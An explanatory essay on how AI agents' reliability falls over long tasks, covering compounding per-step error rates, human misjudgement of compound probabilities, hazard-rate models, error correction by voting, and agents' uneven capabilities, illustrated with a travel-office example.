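Dividing a task into smaller steps hardly changes its estimated chance of success, as long as the success rate is for steps of that size. Suppose an agent gets 95% of its hotel searches right and each search takes five actions. It must then get each action right about 99% of the time. The chance of completing twenty searches is 36% when calculated from the searches at 95% each, and 37% when calculated from their hundred actions at 99% each. Applying the 95% rate for whole searches to the hundred actions would wrongly give 0.6%.

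An office that has already measured an agent's success rate on a shorter job of the same kind doesn't need to count steps. If the agent completes job A with probability *s*, and job B has *k* times as many similar steps, the agent will complete B with probability *s*^*k*. An agent that completes A 90% of the time would complete a job ten times as long about 35% of the time.

### From a success rate to a length

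The same formula can show how many steps an agent can manage at a chosen success rate. If *p*^*n* must equal *s*, taking logarithms of both sides gives the length *H*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Success rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 51 |

At these high per-step success rates, halving the share of steps that fail roughly doubles the length of task the agent can do. Improving from 98% to 99% per step raises the length it can complete half the time from 34 steps to 69, while improving from 90% to 91% raises it only from 6.6 steps to 7.3.

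*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made of short questions can make AI progress look slower than it is. If each model in a series could do tasks twice as long as the one before, going from 1 step to 64, their success rates per step would be 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. Someone who looked only at single steps would see the gains shrink from 21 percentage points to one and might conclude that progress was ending.

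Sinha and colleagues took their assumptions from a 2023 talk in which Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, drew a gloomier conclusion from the same arithmetic. One of his slides was headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (Autoregressive models write one piece of text at a time, each based on what came before.) How much compounding errors matter depends on the success rate per step. At 95%, an agent will almost always fail a hundred-step task unless it can repair its errors, while at 99.9% it will usually complete the task.

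Sinha and colleagues tested how long models could keep up a simple task. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. The seven open models they tested, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, answered without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a steady 99% success rate per turn would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69. Part of the reason for the gap is that the models' accuracy fell as the task went on, so their first-turn scores would have been a poor basis for estimating how long they would last.

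Models that reason before they answer did far better. The researchers named many words at once and found the longest list that each of these models could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If each word carried the same independent risk of error, the success rates per word would be about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. All three models would look perfect on a quiz of single additions, yet GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini's.

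Sinha and colleagues tested 2025 models on sums. They acknowledge that doing well on their test is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, because real agents must choose among many possible actions. The results are good evidence that tiny differences per step can matter a great deal, but they don't show how long a task any of these models could do in an office.

Tiny differences in the success rate per step are also hard to measure. An agent that gets 97% of steps right has about a 5% chance of completing 100 in a row without a mistake. An office that sees such a run therefore can't conclude that the rate is 100%, because the agent may have only a 5% chance of repeating it. By the same 5% standard, the office would need to see about 3,000 steps without a mistake to rule out a rate below 99.9%.

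### Why people guess too high

Psychologists were studying how people judge chains of events long before AI agents existed. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Bar-Hillel had people choose between gambles. Some depended on a single event and others on a series. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe three of the bets:

| Bet | Chance of winning |
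|---|---|
| Draw a red marble from a bag that is half red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, replacing the marble each time | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, replacing the marble each time | 52% |

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and preferred the single draw to getting at least one red in seven. Both times they chose the worse bet, but its chance of winning was only two percentage points lower, so these choices show the direction of the error but not its size.

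People can make both mistakes when judging an agent. A long task is like drawing seven reds in a row, because every step must go right. A vendor who films several attempts and shows only a success is making a bet like the third, because only one attempt has to succeed. People who misjudge agents as they misjudged the marbles will be too impressed by the video and will overestimate the agent's chance of completing a long task.

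Tversky and Kahneman explain the error by anchoring, a tendency to start from an available number and adjust it too little. In one demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune and asked people to say whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

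People can also anchor on the start of their own calculation. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in reverse order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little. Multiplying probabilities makes the result smaller, so someone who adjusts too little will overestimate. A manager who hears that an agent gets 95% of steps right may start at 95% and come down to 80% for a twenty-step job, when the formula gives 36%.

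Another explanation is that people add the chances of success at each stage when they should multiply them. Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971) cite earlier experiments suggesting that many people do this. Their paper, *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, concerns cases where someone must choose correctly at each of several stages, such as picking transport for each part of a journey. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1972 study by the same three researchers as evidence that people overestimate the chance of a whole series going right.

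Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) discuss research arguing that people naturally combine probabilities by adding, and that this limits how well they can reason about chance. For a long task, a weighted average is more plausible than a simple sum, because twenty chances of 95% would add up to 1,900%. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested a model in which people take a weighted average of the separate chances, and that model produces estimates that are systematically too high. An average can't be lower than the lowest chance in it, whereas multiplying the chances of uncertain steps always gives a result below the lowest. If every step has a 95% chance, adding more steps also leaves the average at 95%, so a person who judged an agent this way would hardly lower their estimate for a longer task.

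### A different mistake with a similar name

In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, which is judging that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a forum post, recounts an experiment in which 125 students bet real money on 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students won if their chosen sequence appeared in the rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with a green in front. The shorter sequence must appear whenever the longer one does, so it is the better bet, but 65% of the students chose the longer one, perhaps because it contained more green.

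The manager who guesses 80% for twenty steps hasn't committed this fallacy, since 80% is lower than the 95% chance of getting one step right. The guess is logically possible but much too high. Someone would commit the fallacy by thinking the agent more likely to both find a cheap flight and book a good hotel than to find a cheap flight.

The two errors may still have a common cause. If people average the chances of a likely event and an unlikely one, the result is higher than the unlikely event's own chance, so averaging would also produce the conjunction fallacy. Juslin and colleagues favour this kind of explanation over the usual one, which is that people judge by how well a description fits their idea of a person or thing.

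### What helps people estimate better

More experience with the separate events seems to help only partly. In Nilsson and colleagues' first experiment, it made people better at telling likely combinations from unlikely ones, but they still overestimated the combinations' probabilities by as much as before. When people in the second experiment had memory aids showing the separate probabilities, their estimates improved and they overestimated less.

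For the travel office, this suggests that watching the agent do another fifty hotel searches won't by itself correct the manager's guess about a whole trip. Writing down the success rate for each kind of step probably would help, because the manager could then multiply the rates instead of guessing.

Tversky and Kahneman thought the same error made people too optimistic about projects. Developing a new product requires a series of steps to succeed, and the whole plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is very likely to. They also thought people made the reverse error with complex systems such as nuclear reactors, underestimating the chance that at least one essential component will fail. They based this on their theory and did not measure actual projects, which also run late for many other reasons.

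The experiments used gambles, numbers and short judgements. No published study seems to have tested whether people make this mistake when they estimate an AI agent's chance of completing a long task from its success on single steps. They probably do, since the arithmetic is the same. But the size of the error could differ, especially because people watching an agent rarely know its success rate on each step and may start out thinking it makes no mistakes.

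### Making the estimate

Suppose the office wants the agent to arrange a team meeting in Lisbon for eight people travelling from different cities. The head of the office should write down a guess of the agent's chance of success before doing any arithmetic, so that the result doesn't influence the guess. Say the guess is 90%.

The next job is to list the steps that must succeed and group similar ones. Steps that can fail harmlessly, such as suggesting restaurants, don't belong on the list. Each group then needs a low and a high estimate of its success rate per step. The rates below are invented.

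| Group of steps | Number of steps | Success rate per step | Chance the whole group goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record each person's dates and passport details | 8 | 98% to 99.5% | 85% to 96% |
| Book each person's flights | 8 | 95% to 99% | 66% to 92% |
| Book the hotel and the meeting room | 2 | 90% to 97% | 81% to 94% |
| Keep the total within budget | 1 | 90% to 98% | 90% to 98% |
| Send each person the right itinerary | 8 | 99% to 99.9% | 92% to 99% |
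| **Everything** | **27** | | **38% to 81%** |

The office calculates the last column by raising each rate to the power of the number of steps. Multiplying the low figures together gives 38%, and multiplying the high ones gives 81%. The agent is unlikely to be at the bottom of every range or the top of every range, and the midpoints give 56%.

The guess of 90% is higher than even the most favourable result. To succeed 90% of the time, the agent would have to get each of the 27 steps right about 99.6% of the time on average, or make about one mistake in 250 steps. The head of the office may find it easier to judge whether that error rate is believable than to judge the 90% directly. If the original guess had been 60%, the calculation would have given no reason to change it.

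A real office should take its rates from repeated runs, and its ranges will probably be wider than these. If the agent has booked 20 flights, all correctly, its true success rate could still be as low as 86%, by the same standard as for the 100 flawless steps. Raising that lower limit to 95% would take about 60 correct bookings in a row. If the office has no records for a group of steps, it should test the agent on them before relying on the total.

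The 56% is the chance that the agent gets everything right, but the office may not need a perfect result. At the midpoint rates, the agent would make about 0.6 mistakes per meeting on average, which may be acceptable if someone will check the bookings while they can still be changed.

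## When errors do not simply multiply

The estimate for the Lisbon team meeting came from multiplying success rates. When the assumptions behind that method fail, a long task can be easier or harder than the calculated estimate.

### Averages that hide easy and hard tasks

Suppose half the company's trips are simple, and the agent gets 99.9% of their steps right. The other half involve visas and several airlines, and it gets 90% of those steps right. If every trip has 50 steps, the agent completes about 95% of the simple trips and 0.5% of the complicated ones, or 48% overall. An office that knew only the average success rate per step, just under 95%, would predict that the agent completes about 7% of trips.

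The office can avoid this error by making separate estimates for simple and complicated trips. If it doesn't, the agent will also seem to become more reliable as it works, even though its chance of failing at each step stays the same for both kinds of trip. About 5% of runs fail at the first step. After 20 steps, most of the complicated trips have failed, so nearly 90% of the remaining runs are simple trips, and only about 1.2% fail at the next step.

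A mixture like this probably explains some odd figures in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), a study of nine mostly older models on artificial tasks such as tracking account balances. The models got 61% of steps right on average. At that rate, they would have a 2% chance of completing eight steps and almost no chance of completing a hundred. Mittal instead projects 42% and 24%, and attributes both figures to the average rate. They make more sense as averages of separate projections for each model and task, some with success rates per step close to 100%.

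### Mistakes that the agent repairs

If an agent gets 95% of steps right on the first try, it has a 36% chance of getting 20 steps all right. If it also notices and fixes four-fifths of its mistakes before they do any harm, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and that chance rises to 82%. Multiplying the success rates of the steps still works if a repaired step counts as a success, but counting only first tries will underestimate the agent.

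How often agents repair their mistakes depends partly on whether they get any sign of an error. An airline's site will reject a return date before the departure date, but it will accept a flight to the wrong Portland. In Mittal's study, models rarely recovered after an error. Most of the tasks provided little sign of one, since a wrong account balance looks much like a right one.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

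An agent's early mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues found this in a test where models looked up one number per turn and added it to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. One mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong, yet the models' accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on.

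The conversation might have become too long for the models to handle well, or their own earlier mistakes might have lowered their accuracy. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones. They tested each model separately with an error-free history and with histories in which a chosen share of the answers was wrong, then compared its accuracy at turn 100.

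Both explanations were partly right. Even with an error-free history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, though the larger ones declined less. The more errors the researchers added to the history, the further accuracy fell. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse as the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation after many wrong sums is another wrong sum.

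Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. With reasoning turned on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to their old answers, and their training had rewarded them for getting tasks right, not just for continuing a text plausibly. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not have the same effect.

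This is encouraging for anyone using an agent built on a reasoning model, although the researchers tested only one family of these models. A wrong fact is still dangerous, because a model that adds correctly to a wrong total gets another wrong total.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, using other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general-assistant tasks, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household chores. These figures are loose because they include runs in which an agent repeated a useless action or misjudged its progress, both of which can happen for other reasons.

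Telling models to check their work did not reliably help. When asked to recheck the total at every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra writing used up the amount of text they could hold, and their accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Deleting the older turns from the conversation worked much better, but it suits few tasks. The model was keeping a running total, which depends only on the latest figure, so it lost nothing it needed. On other tasks, Mittal found that shortening the history made models do worse. Each doubling of a task's length cut the odds of success by about 50% with a shortened history and 36% with the full one. Mittal thinks the models had lost earlier reasoning that they still needed. Clearing the travel agent's history each week would remove its old mistakes,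 but also its record of the unpaid refund.

If accuracy falls during a run, an estimate based on short tasks will be too high. In one of Mittal's tasks, the agent had to follow a hidden chain, opening each item to learn where the next one was. Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, completed 87% of eight-step chains. At the same accuracy per step, it would have completed 0.87², or 76%, of sixteen-step chains, but it completed only 13%. The scores are noisy, and one model did better on four steps than on two, but a gap of 63 percentage points is unlikely to be noise alone.

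The evidence from more ordinary tasks is weaker. Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than the product predicts. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks. They assume that tasks of 30 minutes to two hours have about four times as many steps, which predicts 33%, and the model completed only 22%. But those tasks take a person at least six times as long as the shortest ones, and six times as many steps would predict 19%. So whether the model did better or worse than predicted depends on a guess about the number of steps.

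They also report that GLM-4.5 Air, another open model, failed before completing even the first part of a task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. They take this as a sign that errors were causing more errors. But an agent that hasn't finished the first part has had little time for errors to build up, so a simpler explanation is that the longer tasks began with harder parts.

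### Runs that go well or go badly wrong

Suppose the agent gets 5% of bookings wrong, or two out of forty in an average month. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a month with no mistakes is about 13%. But the agent could instead make all its mistakes in one month out of ten, getting twenty bookings wrong that month. The average is the same, but the chance of a perfect month is now 90%. When mistakes cluster, a perfect long run is more likely than you'd get by multiplying the success rates for each booking, but the bad runs are much worse.

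In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude that agents' runs often either go fine or go catastrophically wrong. They treat the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption that the evidence doesn't confirm. Their main example is Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a long time. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a destructive loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's context window was.

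One simulated business is a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no tested theory yet explains how agents fail on long tasks, but some of the studies they review suggest that signs of trouble appear before a run fails. If so, an office could limit the damage by stopping a run when the agent starts repeating itself.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a test that lengthens tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, computer operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. As tasks grew longer, success usually held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply. If each added step carried the same independent risk, the largest drop would come at the start, so multiplying the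 steps' success rates doesn't describe this pattern well.

The breaking point depended on the kind of work. Success on web tasks collapsed after a small extension, while agents coped with longer operating-system and database tasks. The simulated robot's results fell steeply almost from the start. Wang and colleagues say that around the breaking point, failures changed from local errors an agent could recover from to errors that ruined the whole run. Bad plans and forgotten instructions were common causes. A language model classified the failures, and it agreed well with a human expert on a sample of 40.

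HORIZON shows that success can collapse once tasks pass a certain length. This gives the travel office reason not to assume that an agent that handles three linked bookings well will do only slightly worse with six. *The Horizon Gap* claims that when the same task is run repeatedly, some runs go well and others fail disastrously, but HORIZON doesn't show this.

### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

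Researchers can also study the risk of failure without counting steps. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given success so far. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, proposed that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant for each minute the task would take a person. Radioactive atoms also have a constant hazard rate, so an agent's 50% time horizon would be its half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

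One would expect a constant hazard rate if a task were a long series of small steps and the agent had to get them all right. With a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord judged that the constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, although METR's had an extra adjustable number.

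People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard rate would predict. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implied about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was still above 20%. They may have been better at correcting mistakes. Ord also pointed out that a group containing both strong and weak performers would produce the same slow decline even if each person's hazard rate was constant.

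Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to study how machines wear out:

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

Here S(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve. The shape parameter *k* determines whether the hazard rate stays constant (*k* = 1), falls as the task goes on (*k* < 1) or rises (*k* > 1). Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for people. Better models had longer horizons because their λ was larger, while *k* showed no clear trend.

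In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this analysis and withdrew his earlier hypothesis. He puts *k* at about 0.6 for most agents. The difference matters little near the 50% horizon and a great deal far from it, as the figures for a 12-hour horizon show:

| | *k* = 1 (constant) | *k* = 0.6 (agents) | *k* = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | half a second |
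| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 34 minutes |
| 50% horizon | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Success on a 24-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |

A lower *k* therefore makes an agent better at tasks well beyond its 50% horizon and worse at short ones. Someone using the constant-hazard rule would underestimate the agent's chance of completing a 24-hour task and greatly overestimate the length of task it could complete 99% of the time.

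The top row is too uncertain to plan around. The half-second figure for people is purely an extrapolation from the curve, since nobody measured tasks that short. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fitted about equally well, each doing better for seven models. Yet Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's. He slightly prefers the Weibull, but warns that the data don't settle which is right and that 99% horizons are very uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) likewise acknowledges that many variations on its model would be reasonable.

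A *k* below 1 can arise even if agents do not become more dependable as they work. The mixture of simple and complicated trips produced a falling hazard rate, although no single trip became safer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that a curve like METR's can come from tasks whose hazard rates are all constant, or even from tasks whose hazard rates rise.

Repeated runs can help tell these possibilities apart. Suppose an agent has a 12-hour horizon, and someone finds the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, that length should be three hours, a quarter of the horizon, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. It should be shorter if the hazard rate falls during a task and longer if it rises. These predictions assume that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The paper cites an analysis of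 METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which the ordinary horizon was, on average, 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the four-run horizon, which would put the four-run horizon at about five hours for this agent.

Taken at face value, the result means that agents' hazard rates rise during a task, the reverse of what Hamilton's curve seems to show. The paper's analysis of five leading models in METR's older data supports the same conclusion, but its results for the January 2026 tasks depend on how METR obtained the human times. Human time may also be a poor guide to how hard some tasks are for an agent, which would make repeated runs agree more often even if hazard rates didn't rise. A firmer answer would require experiments that vary the length of one task, like those by Sinha and colleagues and by Mittal. Both found that accuracy fell during a run, though Sinha and colleagues traced part of the fall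 to a weakness that the reasoning models they tested didn't share.

For an office choosing a new task from a mixed pile, the curve showing success falling as tasks get longer is still the right kind of guide, whatever causes the fall. Extending a job already under way is different, because the office can also use the agent's results on that job. Three good weeks of travel bookings are evidence that the agent can do this job, but they don't show that it will be more careful in the fourth week.

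### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that good error correction can enable an unreliable model to complete a very long task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number grew.

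The researchers, mostly at Cognizant AI Lab, gave each move to a fresh call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. No call included the long history of the task, so old mistakes couldn't accumulate in the model's context. But a single wrong position would have passed to the next call and ruined the solution.

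To prevent this, the system asked for at least three answers at every step and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of any other. If a model is right with probability *p* and its wrong answers all agree with one another, the chance that the right answer wins by a lead of *k* votes is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

A model that is right 99.9% of the time has practically no chance of making a million correct moves if the system always accepts its first answer. Sampling several answers for each move and requiring one to lead by two votes raises the chance of a perfect solution to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The number of votes needed grows very slowly with the length of the task, so the cost rises only a little faster than the number of steps.

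Voting works only if the wrong answers are mostly independent. If a position leads the model to the same mistake every time, extra votes will confirm it. The researchers therefore discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers of more than about 700 tokens (short pieces of text) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding these answers had little effect on the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting, but the system made every move correctly.

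Voting helped very little in Sinha and colleagues' running-total test. Every vote came from a model given the same long history, so the votes probably shared the same mistakes. In the puzzle, each call received only a short description of the current position.

Meyerson and colleagues tested whether models could carry out a plan, not whether they could make one. They included a correct strategy in every request and divided the work into single moves beforehand. A description of three pegs contained everything the model needed to know about earlier moves. Each position had one right move under the strategy, so the system could count matching answers, and the researchers could measure the error rate on a sample of moves before paying for millions of calls. They acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can solve the puzzle too, but they wanted to find out how far language models could go.

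Some of the office's work is similar. The agent could read each passport number three times and continue only if the readings matched. But if two directors want the same week in Lisbon, there may be no single right answer, and a vote among copies of one model would mostly show what that model usually chooses.

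## Finding the parts of the task the agent is weak at

An agent that can read a passport number may be much worse at choosing between two directors, which is a different kind of work. Longer jobs usually involve more kinds of work, so they are more likely to include one that the agent does badly. If an agent is weak at one kind of work in ten, and its weaknesses fall at random, a job with two kinds of work has a 19% chance of including one it does badly, and a job with eight has a 57% chance.

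### How one weak step limits a job

Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all go right. The agent has a 99.5% chance of getting each of 19 steps right, but only a 60% chance on the other one. Its average success rate per step is 97.5%, but its chance of completing the job is 0.995¹⁹ × 0.60, or 55%.

| Change | Chance of completing the job |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Make the 19 strong steps perfect | 60% |
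| Raise the weak step from 60% to 90% | 82% |
| Give the weak step to a person who always gets it right | 91% |

A vendor could truthfully announce that a new version makes half as many mistakes in searching and filling in forms. If those are the 19 strong steps, the agent's chance of completing the job rises only from 55% to 57%. If three of the 20 steps were the weak kind instead of one, the agent would complete the job only 20% of the time.

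### Why agents are uneven

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls AI models "jagged" because they perform like experts on many hard tasks but fail at some that most people find simple. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives the example of an agent that ran a shop used by Anthropic's employees. It sometimes made up the account that customers should pay into, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost.

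This is partly due to how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Newsroom America explains that this has produced large gains in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. The method is harder to use where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Software could check thousands of practice bookings against a database, but no database records whether the agent was right to give one director the week in Lisbon and not the other.

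How hard people find a part of the task is a poor guide to how well an agent will do it, as Dreyfuss and Raux found with ChatGPT's mathematics. Whether software can check the work is a better clue, but not a complete one. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The coding tasks had the lowest rate, even though programming is supposed to be a strength of these agents. The three kinds of task may also have differed in length.

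*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* searches METR's records for simple, measurable features of tasks that might explain where agents are strong. It found little or no support for any explanation it tested, though its author mostly blames the data and the method. An office therefore can't rely on a rule of thumb to predict where an agent will fail.

A task whose result software can check may still include parts that are much harder to train for, such as thinking of ideas worth trying. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, and scored them on the time it took. People had already made the training very fast. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1% and 1.5% faster, with budgets of up to $10,000 per run, while two older models made no real progress. By METR's very uncertain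 estimate, people had been spending about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original.

### The consultants' experiment

The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a study of people working with a chatbot. It describes the uneven boundary between work that AI improves and work that it makes worse. Tasks on either side can seem equally difficult and belong to the same job.

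Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write good prompts. Some of the consultants did an 18-part task in which they developed an idea for a new product and planned how to sell it. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more parts, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality.

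Other consultants analysed a business case that required combining figures from a spreadsheet with information from interviews. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants reached the right answer. In the two groups with GPT-4, only 60.0% and 70.6% did.

The researchers chose a case that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show how often consultants meet such cases. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model might solve this one easily. It is still relevant that many professionals, working in their own field, failed to notice the model's mistakes. They at least had the chance to catch them, which nobody has when an agent works alone.

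### Strong engineering and weak judgement

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a much longer job. They took the research questions from two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for the conference, with $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credit for computing power. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results on the conference's scale of 1 to 6.

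The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from one fault in their scaffold that the researchers repaired. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem they met. When four rented machines kept crashing, the agent traced the fault to a missing directory. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 project collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

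The papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents started with ideas similar to the original authors', but tested them only on small or artificial datasets and gave up too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents also had access to an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to rethink the research. Both papers also ran a page over the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them unread.

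The agent's repair of those four machines was impressive, but it was no evidence that the agent could tell whether an experiment answered the question, a skill the paper depended on. Because the agent was weak at this, it wasted hundreds of competent experiments on an approach it should have dropped.

Two research questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the questions. A different model or scaffold might have done better, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent failed in nearly all the same ways.

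METR found a similar weakness with different tasks. In the November 2026 tests by Kinniment and colleagues, METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments, and did worse at this than people, according to Newsroom America. Agents seem to be weaker at this kind of work even when the job is short. Scoring an argument probably takes far fewer steps than running a research project, so errors building up over a long run are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

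### How long a weak spot lasts

A list of an agent's weak spots can go badly out of date in less than two years, and so can plans based on it. In late 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* reports that the best model solved about 2% of them, and that the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest to resist AI for at least several years. Just over a month later, OpenAI announced a score of 25%. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the test's hardest tier, which Epoch had added in 2025.

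Mathematics is a favourable case because software can check many of the answers and developers can train on them. Agents have also improved at work that depends on judgement, but from a lower starting point. METR rated the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. However, its staff found none of the designs useful, so a design may not have to be useful to meet the bar. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

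At OpenAI, agents' estimated success on research tasks that take a person two to four hours doubled between March and October. Agents may also help their developers fix the remaining weaknesses sooner. In a report of 5 November, METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The report therefore gives little reason to expect agents' judgement to improve as fast.

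Old weaknesses can also come back. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a difficulty he had thought was in the past. He relies more on users' reactions than on measurement, but his view is still a good reason for the travel office to repeat its tests when the vendor changes the model, including those the old version passed.

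### Mapping a task

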